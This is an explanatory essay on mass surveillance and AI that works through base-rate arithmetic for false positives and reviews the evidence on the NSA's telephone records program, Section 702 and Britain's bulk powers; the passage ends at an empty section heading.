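# Mass Surveillance and AI: How Well It Works, Whom It Wrongly Flags, and What Follows for Repression and Safeguards

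## What mass surveillance does, and why rare targets produce false alarms

Mass surveillance is the collection of data on all or much of a population to find a few people in it. The data may be telephone records, emails, card payments, travel bookings or video from street cameras. The people sought may be terrorists, fugitives or critics of a government. The best-known case is the US National Security Agency (NSA) program that collected records of Americans' telephone calls.

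Bulk collection is intelligence agencies' term for gathering data on many people without first naming a target, in order to search it later. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), which US intelligence leaders requested after Edward Snowden leaked details of the NSA's programs, defines a collection as bulk if a significant portion of the stored data concerns people who were not targets when it was collected. Most of these people never become targets, but agencies keep their data because they usually cannot tell in advance who will matter and cannot go back to record past calls.

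### Four steps, and the one that needed people

A surveillance system works in four steps. An agency collects data. It analyzes the data to produce a list of people or events that deserve a closer look. It investigates the entries on the list, for example by reading a person's messages or sending officers to their door. Then it acts by arresting someone, keeping them off a flight, or closing the file. A mistake does more harm the later it is caught. If an analyst removes a wrong name after a minute's reading, the analyst loses a minute and the person loses a little privacy, but if the name is still there at the last step, an innocent person can lose their liberty.

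For decades, machines did most of the collecting and people did most of the analyzing. In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) explains why by distinguishing surveillance from spying, using the example of a private detective. A detective hired to put someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they talked to and what they bought. If hired to spy on the person, the detective bugs their house or taps their phone and reports what they said. Surveillance became easy once phones logged locations and card companies logged purchases. Much of the result is metadata, which is data about a communication (who, when, how long, from where) without its content, and a computer can sort it without understanding anything. Spying remained labor-intensive because someone still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. The internet therefore brought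 mass surveillance, the collection of data on everyone, well before anyone could do mass spying, which requires understanding that data.

Documents that Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published show how severe this bottleneck was. In 2011, a deputy director in the NSA's signals intelligence directorate said that the agency had massive reserves of information but lacked the capability to exploit it. The US intelligence budget for 2013 included $48.6 million for projects on "Coping with Information Overload". According to a slideshow from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, an analyst given three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow up the interesting one, but a list of three hundred leads, ten of them interesting, is probably not much use.

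Some of the leaked documents, however, describe an agency that was adjusting well. Overload also does not prove that the NSA should have collected less. As the National Research Council committee pointed out, better searching cannot find information that was never collected, and the only remedy is to collect more. But the shortage of analysts also limited how much of the collected data anyone looked at. The committee understood from its briefings that nobody ever examined most of the data that the agencies had incidentally collected about Americans, because analysts' queries did not bring it up.

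In 2015, the same committee thought it unlikely that automatic analysis would replace human analysis. Language models, AI systems trained on text that can read, summarize and compare documents, have made that judgment out of date. Mass spying was still a forecast when Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, distinguished it from mass surveillance. By June 2026, Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, could cite a Financial Times report that intelligence officers now search video by typing a description, such as two men handing a bag to each other or a vehicle that has driven past the same spot several times. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches.

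Once analysis is this cheap, an agency can search everyone's data, not just that of a few suspects. How useful the resulting list is depends on how rare the targets are and how often the search makes mistakes.

### The arithmetic of rare targets

The precision of a screening system is the share of flagged people who really are targets. It is the most important measure for anyone who has been flagged, and it depends on three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of the screened population that belongs to the group sought. Recall, r, is the share of targets that the system flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of people who are not targets that the system flags.

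Take a population of N people. It contains b·N targets, and the system flags r·b·N of them. It also contains (1−b)·N other people, and the system flags f·(1−b)·N of those. Divide the true flags by all the flags, and N cancels:

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1−b))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence.

Suppose that 1,000 terrorists live among 100 million adults, so that b is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also, generously, that an agency's test has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. The test flags 990 of the terrorists. It also flags 1% of the other 99,999,000 adults, or about one million people. Precision is 990 divided by roughly 1,001,000, or about 0.1%, so about 999 of every thousand people flagged are innocent. The vendor could still honestly advertise the test as 99% accurate. Concluding from the 1% false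 positive rate that a suspect has only a 1% chance of being innocent ignores how rare terrorists are, a mistake that statisticians call the base rate fallacy.

Better recall would hardly help. A test that caught every terrorist would add ten names to the 990, and precision would still be 0.1%. Precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, f. If f fell to 1 in 100,000 and recall stayed at 99%, the test would flag about 1,000 innocent people alongside the 990 terrorists, and precision would be about 50%. The list would shrink from about a million names to two thousand, which a police force could investigate. This is the best argument for more accurate prediction. The British think tank Chatham House (2019) suggested that predictive methods could reduce the number of citizens under more invasive monitoring, and in this example they would reduce it by a factor of about five hundred.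 The agency would still have to collect data on all 100 million people to run the test.

This assumes that recall stays the same. Any operator can lower f by raising the threshold at which the system flags someone, but the system will then miss more real targets. heise online's *Unprovoked mass surveillance* illustrates the same trade-off with a bank that tunes its fraud detector to catch every attempt and ends up blocking too many legitimate transfers. A better model can lower both kinds of error at once, so the article's claim that the overall error rate stays the same whatever the operator does holds at best for a fixed system.

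The odds form of Bayes' rule makes it easier to see how good a test would have to be:

precision / (1−precision) = (r/f) · (b/(1−b))

On the left are the odds that a flagged person is a target. On the right are the odds before the flag, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, r/f, which measures how strongly a flag should shift belief. The original test has a likelihood ratio of 99. Before the test, the odds that a given adult is a terrorist are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies them by 99 and leaves them at about 1 to 1,010. That is strong evidence, and it is nowhere near enough. For a flag to mean even odds, the likelihood ratio has to be about as large as 1/b, here 100,000. (A second test would multiply the odds again, but only so far as it does not repeat the mistakes of the one before.)

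The original test is far more precise when its targets are common, even with the same recall and false positive rate. If it looks for a group that makes up 5% of the population, such as sympathizers of a protest movement, there are five million targets, and the test flags 4.95 million of them. It also wrongly flags 950,000 of the other 95 million adults, about as many as before, so precision is about 84%. The odds that a person is a target rise from 1 to 19 before the test to roughly 5 to 1 after the test flags them.

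Even when the target is more common, a mediocre test can still flag mostly the wrong people. Schneier did a similar calculation for sociopaths, assuming they are 4% of people. If a test is right 99% of the time for both sociopaths and non-sociopaths, about 80% of the people it flags are sociopaths. If it is right 90% of the time, only about a quarter are.

Credit card fraud has a similar base rate, which is one reason card companies have detected it so successfully. When Schneier (2006) made the comparison in *Data Mining for Terrorists*, there were 900 million cards in the United States, and thieves misused about 1% of them each year. At that base rate, the 99% test would have a precision of a little over one half, and a false alarm requires only a phone call to the cardholder. For terrorism, Schneier assumed a trillion events a year (calls, emails, purchases), ten of which belonged to real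 plots. A false positive rate of 1% would then produce a billion false alarms for every plot, and 27 million false alarms a day in total.

Readers commenting on the essay rightly objected that the comparison is unfair because it counts cards in one case and events in the other. An agency looks for people, and if it counts people, as in the example above, it gets about a thousand false alarms for every true one, rather than a billion. But a thousand is still far too many if each requires an investigation.

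A search of real data shows the same thing at a much lower false positive rate. Jeff Jonas, a data scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the libertarian Cato Institute recount it in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). In the days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned the information company Seisint, searched its records for people in America with characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, including ethnicity and religion. The search produced 1,200 names, including five of the 19 hijackers.

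If the population is 300 million and only the hijackers count as targets, Asher's recall was 26% and his false positive rate was about 1 in 250,000. A flag from his system was therefore hundreds of times stronger evidence than a flag in the worked example, yet his precision was only 0.4%. He also had the benefit of hindsight, because he ran the search after the attackers and their methods were public.

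Jonas and Harper say the list had a false positive rate of more than 99%. They mean the share of listed people who were innocent, which is one minus the precision. Many writers use the term this way, but its standard statistical meaning is the share of innocent people who are flagged. It is worth checking which rate a figure refers to, because in Asher's case the two differ by a factor of about 250,000.

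### Three uses that people confuse

People who argue about whether mass surveillance works often have different activities in mind. One is following known suspects. An investigator starts with a suspect's phone number or account and looks up that person's contacts, addresses and payments. Jonas and Harper call this subject-based analysis and argue that it could have disrupted the September 11 plot. By late August 2001, the FBI was looking for two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. Al-Hazmi was listed in the San Diego telephone directory. The hijackers shared apartments, credit cards and a frequent flyer number, so finding one could have led to others. Jonas and Harper concede that this is easy to say in hindsight.

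In terms of Bayes' rule, a good seed raises the base rate. Suppose one in 100 of a plotter's contacts is involved in the plot. The 99% test, which was hopeless for the general population, has a precision of 50% when an investigator applies it only to those contacts.

A watch list names people who have already been identified, so a system that looks for them at a border or in a crowd only has to recognize who someone is, not guess what they intend. An officer can often settle the question by looking at a passport. The typical error is mistaken identity. An appendix to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) describes how computers link the wrong records: people use nicknames and maiden names, clerks swap first and last names, two people have the same Social Security number, and a name with a birth date may fit more than one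 person. The base rate matters here too, because few of the people who walk past a camera are on the list. Accurate matching also doesn't help people who should never have been listed.

The remaining use is finding unknown suspects by profile, which Jonas and Harper call pattern-based analysis. The system searches a whole population for people who look like terrorists, though nobody has yet accused them of anything. The worked example applies fully here, and the system also has little to learn from. A bank can train its fraud detector on many thousands of proven frauds a year, but terrorist attacks are few, and each is planned and executed differently. The National Research Council committee of 2008 made the same point about ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who really was a target, which is rarely available for terrorists. Without ground truth to score its flags against, an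 agency can still make its false positive rate as low as it likes by flagging hardly anyone. But it cannot measure its recall at that rate, so it may not know whether its list is any better than names drawn at random.

The committee concluded that automated identification of terrorists was neither feasible nor desirable. It did see a use for searches based on known patterns, such as the preparations for an earlier attack, as long as analysts treat the results as leads. Even a search that catches only imitators of past plots would force terrorists to adopt untried methods.

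In testimony to the US Senate, Taipale (2007) objected that Jonas and Harper had overdrawn a "generally false dichotomy" between following subjects and searching for patterns. The objection has some merit, since investigators can use a profile to sort a suspect's contacts, and what they learn about one suspect can supply the profile for the next search. The base rate is a better guide to false alarms than the name of the method, and it can change during an investigation. A search that begins with a suspect's contacts, moves to their contacts, and then goes one step further may end among strangers, few of whom are more likely to be terrorists than anyone else.

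## The NSA's telephone records program, 2001 to 2019

The NSA's telephone records program started its searches from known suspects, which is a promising approach, but it collected records on nearly everyone in order to follow them. The program is unusually well documented because reviewers with security clearances checked its results several times and published much of what they found.

President George W. Bush first authorized the collection in October 2001, without court orders, as part of a larger program code-named Stellar Wind. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) divides that program into three "baskets": the content of telephone calls and emails, telephone metadata, and email metadata. In May 2006 the collection of telephone metadata was placed under Section 215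 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance requests in secret, ordered telephone companies to send the NSA their new calling records every day, and renewed the orders about every 90 days. Each record gave the two numbers, the date and time, and the length of the call, but not names, the caller's location or anything that was said. The NSA kept the records for five years. The public learned of the program in June 2013, when The Guardian published one of Snowden's leaks.

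### From one number to millions

The NSA searched these records by contact chaining, starting from a suspect's number and retrieving its contacts, then their contacts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, described the procedure in 2014. Its chairman, David Medine, summarized it for Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014).

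An analyst first proposed a seed, the number from which the chain would start. One of 22 designated NSA officials then had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist organization named in the court's orders. For example, two intelligence reports would have been enough if one described a person emailing a known terrorist to help with an attack and the other gave that person's telephone number. If an American used the number, the suspicion could not rest solely on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as attending a rally or a mosque, though these could count alongside other evidence. Approval lasted a year, or six months for an American's number.

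The analyst then ran the query. The software returned every number that had been in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop) and every number in contact with the second-hop numbers (the third). It blocked any attempt to go further.

Analysts wanted the extra hops because a suspect's own calls can fail to show important connections. Suppose suspect A calls B, about whom the NSA knows nothing, and the calls look ordinary. Only B's records show that B also talks to C, another suspect. Or suppose that A calls D, E and F. If E and F always call each other just after one of them has talked to A, while D has no tie to the others, an investigator should start with E and F. Someone who saw only A's calls would have no reason to prefer them.

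In 2012 the court approved automatic searches, which periodically traced the contacts of all approved seeds out to three hops and copied the results into what the NSA called the corporate store. The suspicion standard did not apply to searches of this copy. Analysts could search it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, using numbers that no official had approved and methods other than chaining, and the court's orders did not require the NSA to log these searches. The NSA told the board that it never searched the main database by pattern, but its analysts were allowed to search the corporate store that way.

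How much ended up in the copy depends on how fast a chain grows. The board supposed that each number has 75 contacts and that none of them overlap. The first hop then contains 75 numbers, the second 75 × 75 = 5,625, and the third 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875. The NSA used just under 300 seeds in 2012. At that rate, the board estimated, the corporate store would hold records involving more than 120 million telephone numbers. This is an illustration rather than a count. Friends have friends in common, which makes the real total smaller, while a pizzeria or an airline has far more than 75 callers and links people who have never heard of each other. (NSA technicians could remove such high-volume numbers before analysts searched.)

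Each added hop also reduces the advantage of starting from a suspect. Suppose a seed has five accomplices, all among the 75 direct contacts. The base rate is 1 in 15 in the first hop, but it falls to 5 in 5,700, or 1 in 1,140, over two hops and to about 1 in 85,500 over three. That is hardly better than the rate in the general population in the earlier example, where 1 adult in 100,000 was a terrorist. Only additional evidence, such as the timing of E's and F's calls, can make up for such a low base rate.

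The board therefore recommended limiting queries to two hops, which in its example reduces the telephone numbers a query can reach by a factor of about 75. Even the two members who defended the program agreed, and one of them, Rachel Brand, expected no loss of operational value.

### What became of the tips

NSA analysts passed on only a tiny part of what they could see. From May 2006 to May 2009, the agency sent the FBI and other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 telephone numbers, or fewer than a thousand a year. The best evidence on whether the NSA chose the right numbers comes from the earlier Stellar Wind years, when the FBI reviewed the tips it had received to see what they had led to.

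An FBI study of tips from the program's first years found that 1.2% had made a significant contribution to detecting terrorist activity in the United States, GantNews reported when the government released the inspectors general's findings. FBI officials nevertheless called the program useful. The public version of the inspectors general's review, the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program*, had already appeared in 2009. According to the Lincoln Daily News (2009), it found that most leads had no connection to terrorism, but FBI agents thought the mere possibility of a useful one was reason enough to pursue them.

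That reasoning would justify investigating any list of names, even one taken from a telephone book, so the percentage matters. As a measure of precision, 1.2% is respectable compared with the 0.1% for the test in the earlier example. The FBI's standard was also stricter than precision, because a tip could correctly identify someone with terrorist ties and still contribute nothing significant. But the study covered all of Stellar Wind's tips, including some from the content of calls and emails, so it does not isolate the value of telephone records. The percentage also does not show how many of the useful tips the FBI would have obtained anyway.

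In 2014, New America, a Washington think tank, examined the cases of 225 people charged with terrorism in the United States since September 11 to find what had prompted each investigation. Telephone records collected under Section 215 had an identifiable role in at most 1.8% of the cases, or about four. Informants, tips from families and communities, and other ordinary police sources accounted for far more. The FBI's count is closer to a measure of precision and New America's is closer to recall, and the program did poorly on both. However, New America worked from public records, and prosecutors do not always disclose a classified source, so settling the matter required someone with access to the secret files.

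### Twelve success stories

After Snowden's leaks, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism cases in which Section 215 or Section 702, a separate law for monitoring foreigners abroad, had "contributed to a success story". Twelve involved Section 215. The oversight board studied classified material on all twelve and questioned officials. In each case, it asked what the telephone records had contributed and whether investigators could have got the same information with a narrower request.

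They considered seven kinds of value, including confirming a detail, ranking urgent leads, finding an unknown suspect and establishing that a foreign plot had no American connection. In five of the twelve cases, the records had helped to establish that there was no American connection. In the other seven, the records had added or confirmed details about people or plots already under investigation, and in nearly every one of those the FBI had obtained the same information independently. Four cases were urgent enough for speed to matter, but the quick results did not help to disrupt an attack in any of them.

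The most famous of the twelve was the plot to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. The NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to the courier to ask how to mix the ingredients for explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. Zazi learned of the surveillance and gave up the plan. The telephone records program's one concrete contribution to the case was a previously unknown phone number belonging to an accomplice, Adis Medunjanin. The FBI already knew about Medunjanin and did not arrest him until January 2010, so it had plenty of time to get the number another way.

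The NSA queried the records about a plot against the New York Stock Exchange and about David Headley, who had helped organize the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, after investigators had identified the people involved in each case. It sent the FBI phone numbers that agents already had.

The remaining case is that of Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a telephone number in Somalia that it associated with the militant group al-Shabaab, and found an indirect link to a number in San Diego. The FBI traced the San Diego number to Moalin, whom it had investigated some years before and dropped for lack of information. It reopened the case, and in 2013 a court convicted him and three other men of sending money to al-Shabaab. None of the four was accused of planning an attack. The board thought this was the only case in which the program had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect. But Moalin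 was not entirely unknown, since the FBI had an old file on him and his number had already turned up in other open investigations, so agents might have noticed it without the NSA. The NSA might also have found the link by asking telephone companies about the Somali number alone, although the board conceded that conventional methods would probably have been slower and might have missed it.

Medine told Congress that the board knew of no counterterrorism investigation into a threat against the United States that had turned out differently because of the program. The board voted three to two to recommend that the government end the program, which the majority believed Section 215 had never authorized.

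### A smaller program that collected more than expected

Congress took most of that advice in the USA Freedom Act of 2015. PCLOB's report on the successor program explained that the act barred the government from using its business records authority for bulk collection. The telephone companies kept their own records. With a court order for a particular seed, the NSA could obtain only the records of the seed's contacts and of those contacts' contacts.

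A small number of orders produced a very large number of records. In 2018 the government obtained 14 such orders and, according to PCLOB, used them to collect 434 million records (some of them duplicates) on more than 19 million different telephone numbers, probably mostly second-hop contacts. An average order therefore reached about 1.4 million numbers. In the board's example, where each number had 75 contacts, two hops reached 5,700 numbers and three reached about 428,000. The average order in 2018 thus reached about three times as many numbers in two hops as the example that had caused such alarm did in three. For two hops to reach 1.4 million numbers, each number needs nearly 1,200 contacts on average. Few people have that many, but a bank's customer service line does, and one or two such lines in the first hop are enough to produce a total that large.

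In four years, the NSA wrote only 15 intelligence reports from the program. Two gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one led it to open an investigation.

The program also had a kind of error that the old one could not have had. To build a two-hop chain, the NSA sent a company the seed, received the first-hop numbers, and then used those numbers to request the second hop. Some of the first-hop data were corrupted, so the NSA requested the calling records of people who had never been in contact with the seed, which it had no legal authority to do. A single wrong number at the first hop brings in all of a stranger's contacts at the second. The NSA stopped using the program in 2019.

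### Whether counting foiled plots is fair

The program's defenders, who never claimed that it had foiled a series of attacks by itself, thought that critics were judging it by the wrong standard. Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, the two board members who dissented in 2014, made the best case for this view.

Brand thought the main benefit of the database was having it ready when needed, and that its usefulness might become clear only in the next large plot, when analysts would have to search years of records from several companies within hours. Some officials compared it to fire insurance, which people keep even though their house has not burned down. Cook gave more weight to everyday uses: deciding which leads to follow first, checking what other sources reported, and providing "peace of mind" that a foreign plot had not reached the United States. But she agreed that the government had not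 yet shown that the program as it stood justified the risks to privacy.

They were right that a count of foiled plots proves little by itself, because large plots are rare. A program that foils three of them every seven years on average would still have a 5% chance of foiling none in a given seven years (e⁻³, if the successes come at random). Seven years without a foiled plot therefore cannot rule out that a program stops one every two or three years, which would make it well worth having. The count can also overstate a program's value by including a plot that the FBI would have stopped without it.

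The board applied a better test by asking what would have happened in each case without the program. Its result is much harder to explain away than the absence of foiled plots, because the agencies chose the twelve cases themselves and had every reason to choose their strongest. If the program regularly supplied something that investigators could not get elsewhere, at least a few of the twelve should have shown it clearly. The insurance argument is also weakened by the plots that did occur. The program gave no warning of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the failed car bomb in Times Square.

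In principle, the database offered a real advantage in speed. Without it, the FBI had to send a separate demand to each company and might wait days for an answer, and regulations required companies to keep calling records for only 18 months. Brand and other defenders pointed to Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers, who had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know where they came from. Brand believed that the database could have been instrumental in preventing the attacks. The board's majority replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American companies who was calling it. That seems right, and the CIA already knew that al-Mihdhar had a US visa and failed to tell the FBI. Still, somebody has to think of making such a request and then send it. A database makes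 checking a number much easier, which matters in a bureaucracy that missed several chances to find him. This supports giving the government quick access to suspects' records, which it can arrange without storing everyone else's. Cryptographers have since designed ways to trace chains of contacts while keeping bystanders' records hidden.

Broad coverage matters most for ruling out an American connection, because a search that finds nothing is only as reassuring as the records are complete. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a foreign plotter has an accomplice in the United States. If the database would reveal such a link 90% of the time, an empty search lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would do so only half the time, the chance is still 11%. The NSA did not receive every company's records in full, and none of those records covered email. The majority doubted that reassurance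 about plots with no American target could justify routinely collecting the whole country's calling records.

Cook also argued that the loss of privacy was small because people saw less than 0.0001% of individuals' information. In a country of a little over 300 million, that would be about 300 people, roughly the number of seeds in 2012. This figure is hard to reconcile with the 2,900 numbers that analysts had picked out and reported in the three years to May 2009, and it leaves out what software did with the millions of numbers in the corporate store. Her point that collecting a record harms a person less than reading it is reasonable, but she needs a better figure to support it.

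None of this settles the value of bulk telephone data everywhere. A British review in 2016 reached a more favorable verdict on similar powers.

### What better analysis could have fixed

The program failed in several different ways, and more capable software would have helped with only some of them.

Better models seem most likely to help with the large number of weak tips. In the FBI's study, 12 of every 1,000 tips were useful. If a model could discard nine tenths of the useless ones without losing any of the 12, the FBI would receive about 111 tips, and 11% of them would be useful instead of 1.2%. This is plausible, because a model that compares a phone number with everything else the agencies know about its owner can recognize that the number belongs to a pizzeria, or notice that two people's calls follow the same unusual rhythm. FBI agents would then look into the lives of fewer innocent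 people.

In about half of the board's twelve cases, the NSA's report was worth little because the FBI already had the same information. Software could compare a report with the FBI's files and save an agent from reading the same information twice, but it could not make that information new. If the seed is someone the FBI is already investigating thoroughly, even a perfect analysis of that person's calls will mostly repeat what is in the file.

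Software might have solved part of the corrupted-data problem. A program that checked first-hop numbers against the rest of the seed's records might have found the ones that did not fit and stopped before requesting the second hop. It could not have recovered the number the seed had really called if the company had never sent it. A more capable model that treated the bad data as accurate would have produced a more convincing account of a connection that did not exist.

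The most serious limit of calling records is that they often contain no sign of a plot. Someone who plans an attack alone has no accomplice to call, and people who conspire through messaging apps leave nothing in the telephone company's files. Even when the records include plotters' calls, as they did in Zazi's case, they look like calls between friends. His records could link him to Medunjanin, but the NSA discovered him through a question about explosives that he emailed to the courier, whose email it was already reading.

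## British bulk powers and Section 702: the evidence that large-scale collection helps

The NSA was reading that courier's email under Section 702, the law that allows it to monitor foreigners abroad. Reviewers who saw the secret files have judged Section 702 far more favorably than the telephone records program. A British review with similar access went further, finding that bulk collection itself was useful.

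### A British review of four powers

In 2016 Parliament was debating a bill to put the intelligence agencies' bulk powers on a clear legal footing. The agencies are MI5, which works mainly inside the UK, MI6, which runs agents abroad, and GCHQ. The opposition wanted independent evidence that the agencies needed these powers. The fullest public answer is the *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) by David Anderson, a barrister who was then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation.

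Anderson chose three colleagues who already had high security clearance: a former technology director of GCHQ, a former intelligence director of the National Crime Agency, and a barrister who had acted in the interests of terrorism suspects in secret proceedings. The team questioned about 85 intelligence officials, watched analysts at work and read reports written during the operations. They had to work fast, and Anderson submitted his final report two months after the government published his terms of reference, according to the civil liberties group Liberty (2016).

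The agencies supplied about 60 detailed case studies. The team asked whether a bulk power had contributed significantly to each result, and whether a less intrusive method could have achieved the same. Anderson put the burden of proof on the agencies. He also demanded internal documents discussing the powers, including unflattering ones. He was not asked to judge whether the benefits justified the intrusion, because the government left that question to Parliament.

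He found a proven operational case for three of the four powers:

| Power | What the agencies collect | Anderson's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Traffic on selected international cables, including content | Vital. Just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports drew on it |
| Bulk acquisition | Telecommunications companies' records of who contacted whom, without content | Crucial, above all for identifying suspects quickly inside Britain |
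| Bulk personal datasets | Lists of people, such as travel and passport records | Of great use, above all for working out who someone is |
| Bulk equipment interference | Data from hacked devices whose owners the agency often cannot name in advance | Promising but unproven, because no agency had used it |

In the great majority of the cases, he concluded, no other method could have replicated what the bulk power contributed.

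In one case from 2015, GCHQ searched its intercepted data for new phones that known terrorist plotters might be using. It found one number, traced that phone's contacts, and combined the results with records from telephone companies. No single phone would necessarily have looked suspicious, but together they looked like the phones of a cell preparing an attack. GCHQ then examined the content of the cell's communications, and the police stopped the plot hours before the attack was due. The agencies had no other leads. GCHQ was using contact chaining, as the NSA did, but its analysts could also check the chain against what the people in it were saying.

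After a kidnapping in Afghanistan, GCHQ at first had no intelligence about the kidnappers. It used communications metadata to locate the hostages within 72 hours, and the content of the kidnappers' messages then showed that the hostages were in imminent danger. British forces rescued them. Anderson thought it highly likely that without bulk interception at least one hostage would have died before a rescue attempt.

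MI5's search for a suspected suicide bomber in 2004 and 2005 shows how a search of this kind can overcome a low base rate. MI5 knew that the man was British, roughly how old he was, and something about his past travel, which left 27,000 candidates. Biographical and travel datasets cut the number to 3,000, more travel data cut it to 40, and passport data left one. The search could narrow the pool this far because MI5 had good reason to think its target was in it, and because each step checked a known fact about him, which is much stronger evidence than a match to a general profile of terrorists.

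But the same procedure can also produce a name when the original tip is wrong. In 2014 MI5 had a single identifier for an al-Qaeda member who was supposedly helping suicide bombers in Britain. It used its datasets to find a strong candidate, investigated him with more intrusive methods, and concluded that he posed no threat. The agencies presented the case as a success because it freed investigators for other work. That is fair, but the datasets had also helped cause a false alarm about this man.

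Liberty argued that the agencies could have achieved some of these results by intercepting known suspects and following their contacts, a method called chaining. Anderson replied that chaining finds only people who use the same form of communication as the suspect. In a 2013 case, extremists in Syria switched between several forms of communication, and he was satisfied that chaining would have missed the key email account.

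Bulk interception may have its clearest advantage in defending computer networks. GCHQ reported that 95% of the cyberattacks on Britain that the agencies detected in the first half of 2016 were discovered only through bulk data. An agency that looks mainly at bulk data will find most attacks there, and the figure leaves out attacks that nobody detected. Still, bulk interception suits this task for the same reasons that fraud detection suits banks. GCHQ was handling over 200 incidents a month, known malware leaves traces that software can recognize, and a false alarm may waste only a technician's time.

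### How Section 702 works

Under Section 702, an NSA analyst chooses a foreigner who is reasonably believed to be outside the United States and is likely to have useful intelligence. The target need not have done anything wrong. The analyst enters selectors, such as the target's email address or phone number, and American communications companies must help the NSA collect the target's messages, including their content. A court approves the general rules, but not each target. There were nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. When an American writes to one of them, the NSA collects that message too.

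This collection is very large in scale, but it is not bulk collection as the National Research Council defines it, because the stored messages are mostly those of current targets. In part of its bulk interception, GCHQ similarly compares the traffic on a cable with a list of selectors and discards whatever does not match. British law treats this as a bulk power because GCHQ must briefly hold a copy of all the traffic. The National Research Council counts data as collected only if an agency stores it for more than a few hours, so by its definition these searches are targeted. Some of the successes of "bulk" interception are therefore successes of following known suspects. GCHQ also stores unselected data from a smaller number of cables for more complicated searches, and Anderson confirmed that both processes contributed significantly to its work.

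In 2014, a few months after recommending an end to the telephone records program, the US oversight board found that Section 702 had helped uncover previously unknown terrorist plots. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information collected under Section 702. The board reviewed the program again in 2023 and concluded that it made the country safer, according to Reason's *Government Watchdog Calls Out Dangers in Section 702 Surveillance* (2023). All five members wanted Congress to renew the law and also wanted reforms, the legal publication Lawfare reported.

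They split three to two over the report itself, mainly over a recommendation that a court should approve searches for Americans' messages. The two dissenters, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, called it "contrary to the evidence and unmoored from the law", according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. But they also said the program was so valuable that no member would let it lapse. This agreement is impressive because the majority had shown it was willing to criticize the program.

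According to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), officials say Section 702 has helped disrupt potential terrorist attacks, given them insight into ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure, and contributed to the 2022 drone strike that killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahri.

### Why these programs did better than American phone records

The telephone records program also started from known suspects, so starting from suspects cannot be the whole explanation. Its searches returned lists of who had called whom, whereas Section 702 gives analysts a suspect's own messages. Content was also important in Britain. Analysts used it in six of the 13 interception cases that the review describes, and content supplied two thirds of GCHQ's highest-grade reporting from intercepted material.

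Bulk collection is also more useful against targets abroad, where the alternatives are worse. The FBI could demand an American's calling records from a telephone company, but GCHQ could not send such a demand to a company in Syria and expect a prompt answer. Even where a foreign company might cooperate, the request usually had to go through another government.

The programs also have uses beyond terrorism. In one year, GCHQ's analysis of intercepted data led to the seizure of more than 11 tonnes of cocaine. Drug trafficking, cyberattacks and the online abuse of children are far more common than terrorist plots, so an agency has more real targets to find and more chances to learn whether its methods work.

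None of this explains the favorable verdict on bulk acquisition, which, like the NSA's program, collected records of domestic communications but not their content. Anderson pointed to differences between the two programs in the data, the permitted purposes and how much the agencies used them. In 2015 GCHQ found 141,251 identifiers of interest in this data that contributed directly to intelligence reports, while the NSA had used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. But heavier use doesn't establish that the data was more valuable. A better explanation may be that MI5 runs its own investigations and searched the data when it had a specific question. In several cases it knew that a suspect had bought a new phone, found the number in the bulk records, and then intercepted that phone. The NSA was sending tips to another agency, which often already had the information.

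The difference also arises partly because the reviews used different standards. The American board looked for cases where the program had changed the outcome. Anderson looked for a significant contribution, and counted speed and sparing bystanders from more intrusive methods as benefits. Some British cases would probably fail the American test. For example, MI5 conceded that it could have identified an Irish dissident republican's phone in 2014 by another method, though more slowly and only by gathering information about many other people's phones.

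### Whether software could replace bulk collection

The White House asked whether software could let agencies collect information about chosen targets instead of collecting in bulk. The National Research Council committee answered that no software can fully replace bulk collection for answering questions about the past once a new target becomes known. The committee considered contact chaining, keeping track of a target who changes phones, and ranking leads by urgency, all of which depend partly on old data.

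More capable AI does not change this, but the government does not have to keep the old records itself. The committee accepted that companies' own data could be a partial substitute if they kept it long enough and agencies could get it quickly. Software could help agencies get it faster. MI5 valued bulk acquisition largely because it put several companies' records into one searchable database. In 2016 British officials were planning a filter that would search the companies' separate databases together. Anderson doubted it could fully imitate a single database, but said his conclusion might change if it did.

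The committee did not judge whether the intelligence lost by ending bulk collection would matter, and it saw no conflict between its findings and the oversight board's conclusion about telephone records. It recommended better control over how analysts use the data. An agency could keep the data in an isolated system, where software checks each query against the rules and records it for auditors.

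### What sixty chosen cases can prove

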